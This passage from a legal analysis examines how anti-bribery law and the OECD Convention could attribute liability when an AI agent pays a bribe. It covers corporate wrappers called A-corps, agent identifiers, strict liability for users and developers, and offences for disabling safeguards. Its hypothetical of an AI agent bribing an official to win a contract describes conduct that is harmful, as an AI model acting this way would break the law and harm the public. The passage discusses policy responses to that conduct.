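1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A change of owner takes effect only when the public record shows it.
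2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI agents, such as permission to spend up to $100.
3. An AI agent that wants to make a payment or sign a contract presents a digital credential. The other side checks it against a public registry.
4. The law treats the act as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot escape liability by blaming one of its AI agents.
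5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the chain of permissions back to the A-corp and its owner.

The A-corp would own money and other property, so a court could fine it or confiscate its assets. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little capital or used it to hide fraud, and limited liability would not protect owners who ordered a crime.

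In the test case, the A-corp's main advantage is that the three transfers would carry a signature leading to the UK company. Variant D would then become one of the other variants, and the SFO could investigate what the director intended. The A-corp would also solve part of the problem with the UK's failure-to-prevent offence, because a company can be an "associated person" and software cannot. An A-corp that bid for the port on the UK company's behalf would qualify because it would be performing services for that company. Arbel and colleagues attribute an AI agent's acts to the A-corp, but a bribery charge would still need a rule that attributes a guilty state of mind to it.

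A corrupt official is unlikely to check an AI agent's credentials before taking a bribe. Arbel and colleagues accept that market incentives will not ensure identification when both parties prefer secrecy, as in money laundering. They would therefore require AI agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses to verify their credentials. Businesses that failed to do so could share liability for the harm.

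This answer works well where a regulated business, such as a wallet provider or an exchange, handles the payment. It is weaker for a direct transfer between unhosted wallets, where the first check might come only when the brother sold the tokens. Arbel and colleagues argue that an unregistered AI agent would also find it harder to rent computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But a seller that is paid in advance may not care whether it can sue the customer.

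Limited liability creates another problem. If an A-corp owns $100,000 and the port contract would bring its owners $300,000 in profit, losing the A-corp would cost them less than losing the contract. Arbel and colleagues reply that legislatures could widen the owners' liability, or make it unlimited, if experience showed a need. In a bribery case, a court could also confiscate the profits from the owners if national law allows it to trace the proceeds to them.

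Compulsory registration would burden people whose AI agents only book trains. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance. A bribery law could be narrower still and require registration only for AI agents that bid for public contracts or make large payments. State P could itself impose the requirement for bidding agents through its tender conditions.

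Some countries would stay out of the scheme, and an A-corp registered in one country might do business in dozens of others. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, much as they already recognise foreign companies. Until then, they expect the rules of the largest economies to put pressure on other countries. A government can apply this pressure by barring businesses in its market from dealing with unregistered AI agents, on the model of the GENIUS Act's treatment of foreign issuers. But a state that earns money from lax registration might accept the lost business, as some states with secretive company registers have done.

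### Identifiers

A simpler proposal is to give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate. Krook discusses a version in which an AI agent must identify itself and its owner before using a platform. An identifier is much cheaper than an A-corp and would not need a new kind of company, but it has no assets to confiscate. If the wallet provider recorded the identifier with each transfer, investigators could use the register to find out who had deployed the AI agent.

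Krook's objection to punishing AI agents also applies to identifiers, because a user can create another agent with a new one, but it has less force when identifiers are used to find people. A driver who buys a new car after a crash can still be held liable for the crash if the old number plate leads to the right person.

The register must therefore verify the owner, and false registration would have to be an offence, because a stolen identifier would otherwise lead investigators to an innocent person. Developers and cloud hosts could do some of the checking, since they already bill their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud hosts verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule would help in Variant D even if the AI agent carried no identifier.

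### Liability for users and developers

Krook doubts that identification is enough and also wants to change who is liable. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be liable under the UK's Animals Act 1971 when the animal escapes and hurts someone. Users who deliberately disabled a model's safeguards would commit a separate offence.

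The best argument for this comes from Variant C. The company chose to use an AI agent, gave it a wallet and stood to gain the contract, so it should bear the risk. It could also limit the wallet's spending or have an employee approve payments, which the public of State P could not do.

Krook concedes that an AI agent may break the law without any warning from its past behaviour. If the test for liability required a known danger, a user who had no reason to expect a bribe would escape liability. If the test did not require one, careful users would need a defence of adequate procedures. Strict liability also does not help identify the operator, so in Variant D prosecutors would still have no one to charge, even though the offence would be easier to prove.

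The offence of disabling safeguards is easier to justify because it punishes a deliberate act. It would need an exception for legitimate research, since researchers disable safeguards to test them. The offence would not cover an operator whose AI agent paid a bribe with its safeguards intact.

When nobody can find the user, Krook thinks the developer or whoever deployed the AI agent must answer for the crime in some way, or there will be no deterrence. Krook admits it is unclear how. Without the user's instructions, a prosecutor cannot show whether the model followed or ignored them.

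Krook suggests using the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a company's systems, policies and practices can reveal its state of mind. Krook would apply it to developers that release AI agents without proper testing, but it seems better suited to the operator. If a company rewarded its AI agent only for winning contracts, let it pay anyone and ignored its reports, a court might infer that the company meant it to do whatever was necessary. In Variant C the company could point to its ban on bribes, and the court would have to ask whether anyone had enforced it. But Krook infers only recklessness from a poor safety culture, and recklessness is not enough for bribery.

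Krook also proposes strict liability for developers when their AI agents create systemic risks, meaning large harms that spread through a society or an economy, by analogy with chemical companies that pollute rivers. A single $60,000 bribe would hardly qualify, though a model that bribed officials in 40 countries might. Developers can fairly object that they would be paying for strangers' crimes. The reply is that they decide how much testing to do and whom to serve, and can spread the cost across their customers. This reply is more persuasive for developers that run their models for customers than for those that publish them.

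### What would need a change to the Convention

States could adopt most of these proposals through national law alone. The Convention sets a minimum, so a Party can also punish conduct other than intentional bribery, confiscate property without a conviction or require AI agents to carry identifiers. Article 2 already covers legal persons, and an A-corp would be one.

The Convention requires Parties to provide legal assistance and extradition only for intentional bribery, so a country that prosecuted an operator under Krook's strict liability rule could not rely on it to get help from other Parties.

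| Proposal | National law | New commentary | Change to the Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confiscation without a conviction | Enough | Could encourage Parties to adopt it | Only to make it compulsory |
| A-corps | Enough, plus agreements on recognition | Could confirm that Article 2 covers them | Not needed |
| Identifiers | Enough, plus shared technical standards | Could encourage their use | Not needed |
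| Systems intentionality | Enough | Could confirm that systems are evidence of intention | Not needed if a court still finds intention |
| Strict liability for users or developers | Enough for domestic cases | Cannot remove the word "intentionally" | Needed to oblige other Parties to help |

An amendment would be slow. Under Article 16, any Party can propose one, but the Parties must normally adopt it by consensus, and unless they agree otherwise, it takes effect only after all of them have ratified it. A single government could block it to protect its AI companies. A new commentary would be easier because it would need no ratification, and courts could use it to interpret the text if all the Parties agreed to it.

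The OECD's Council could act sooner by recommending that Parties help one another voluntarily when an AI agent paid the bribe and nobody has yet proved intent. It could ask them to preserve the agent's logs and freeze the tokens while investigators look for the operator, which would go beyond the non-coercive help that UNCAC already requires.
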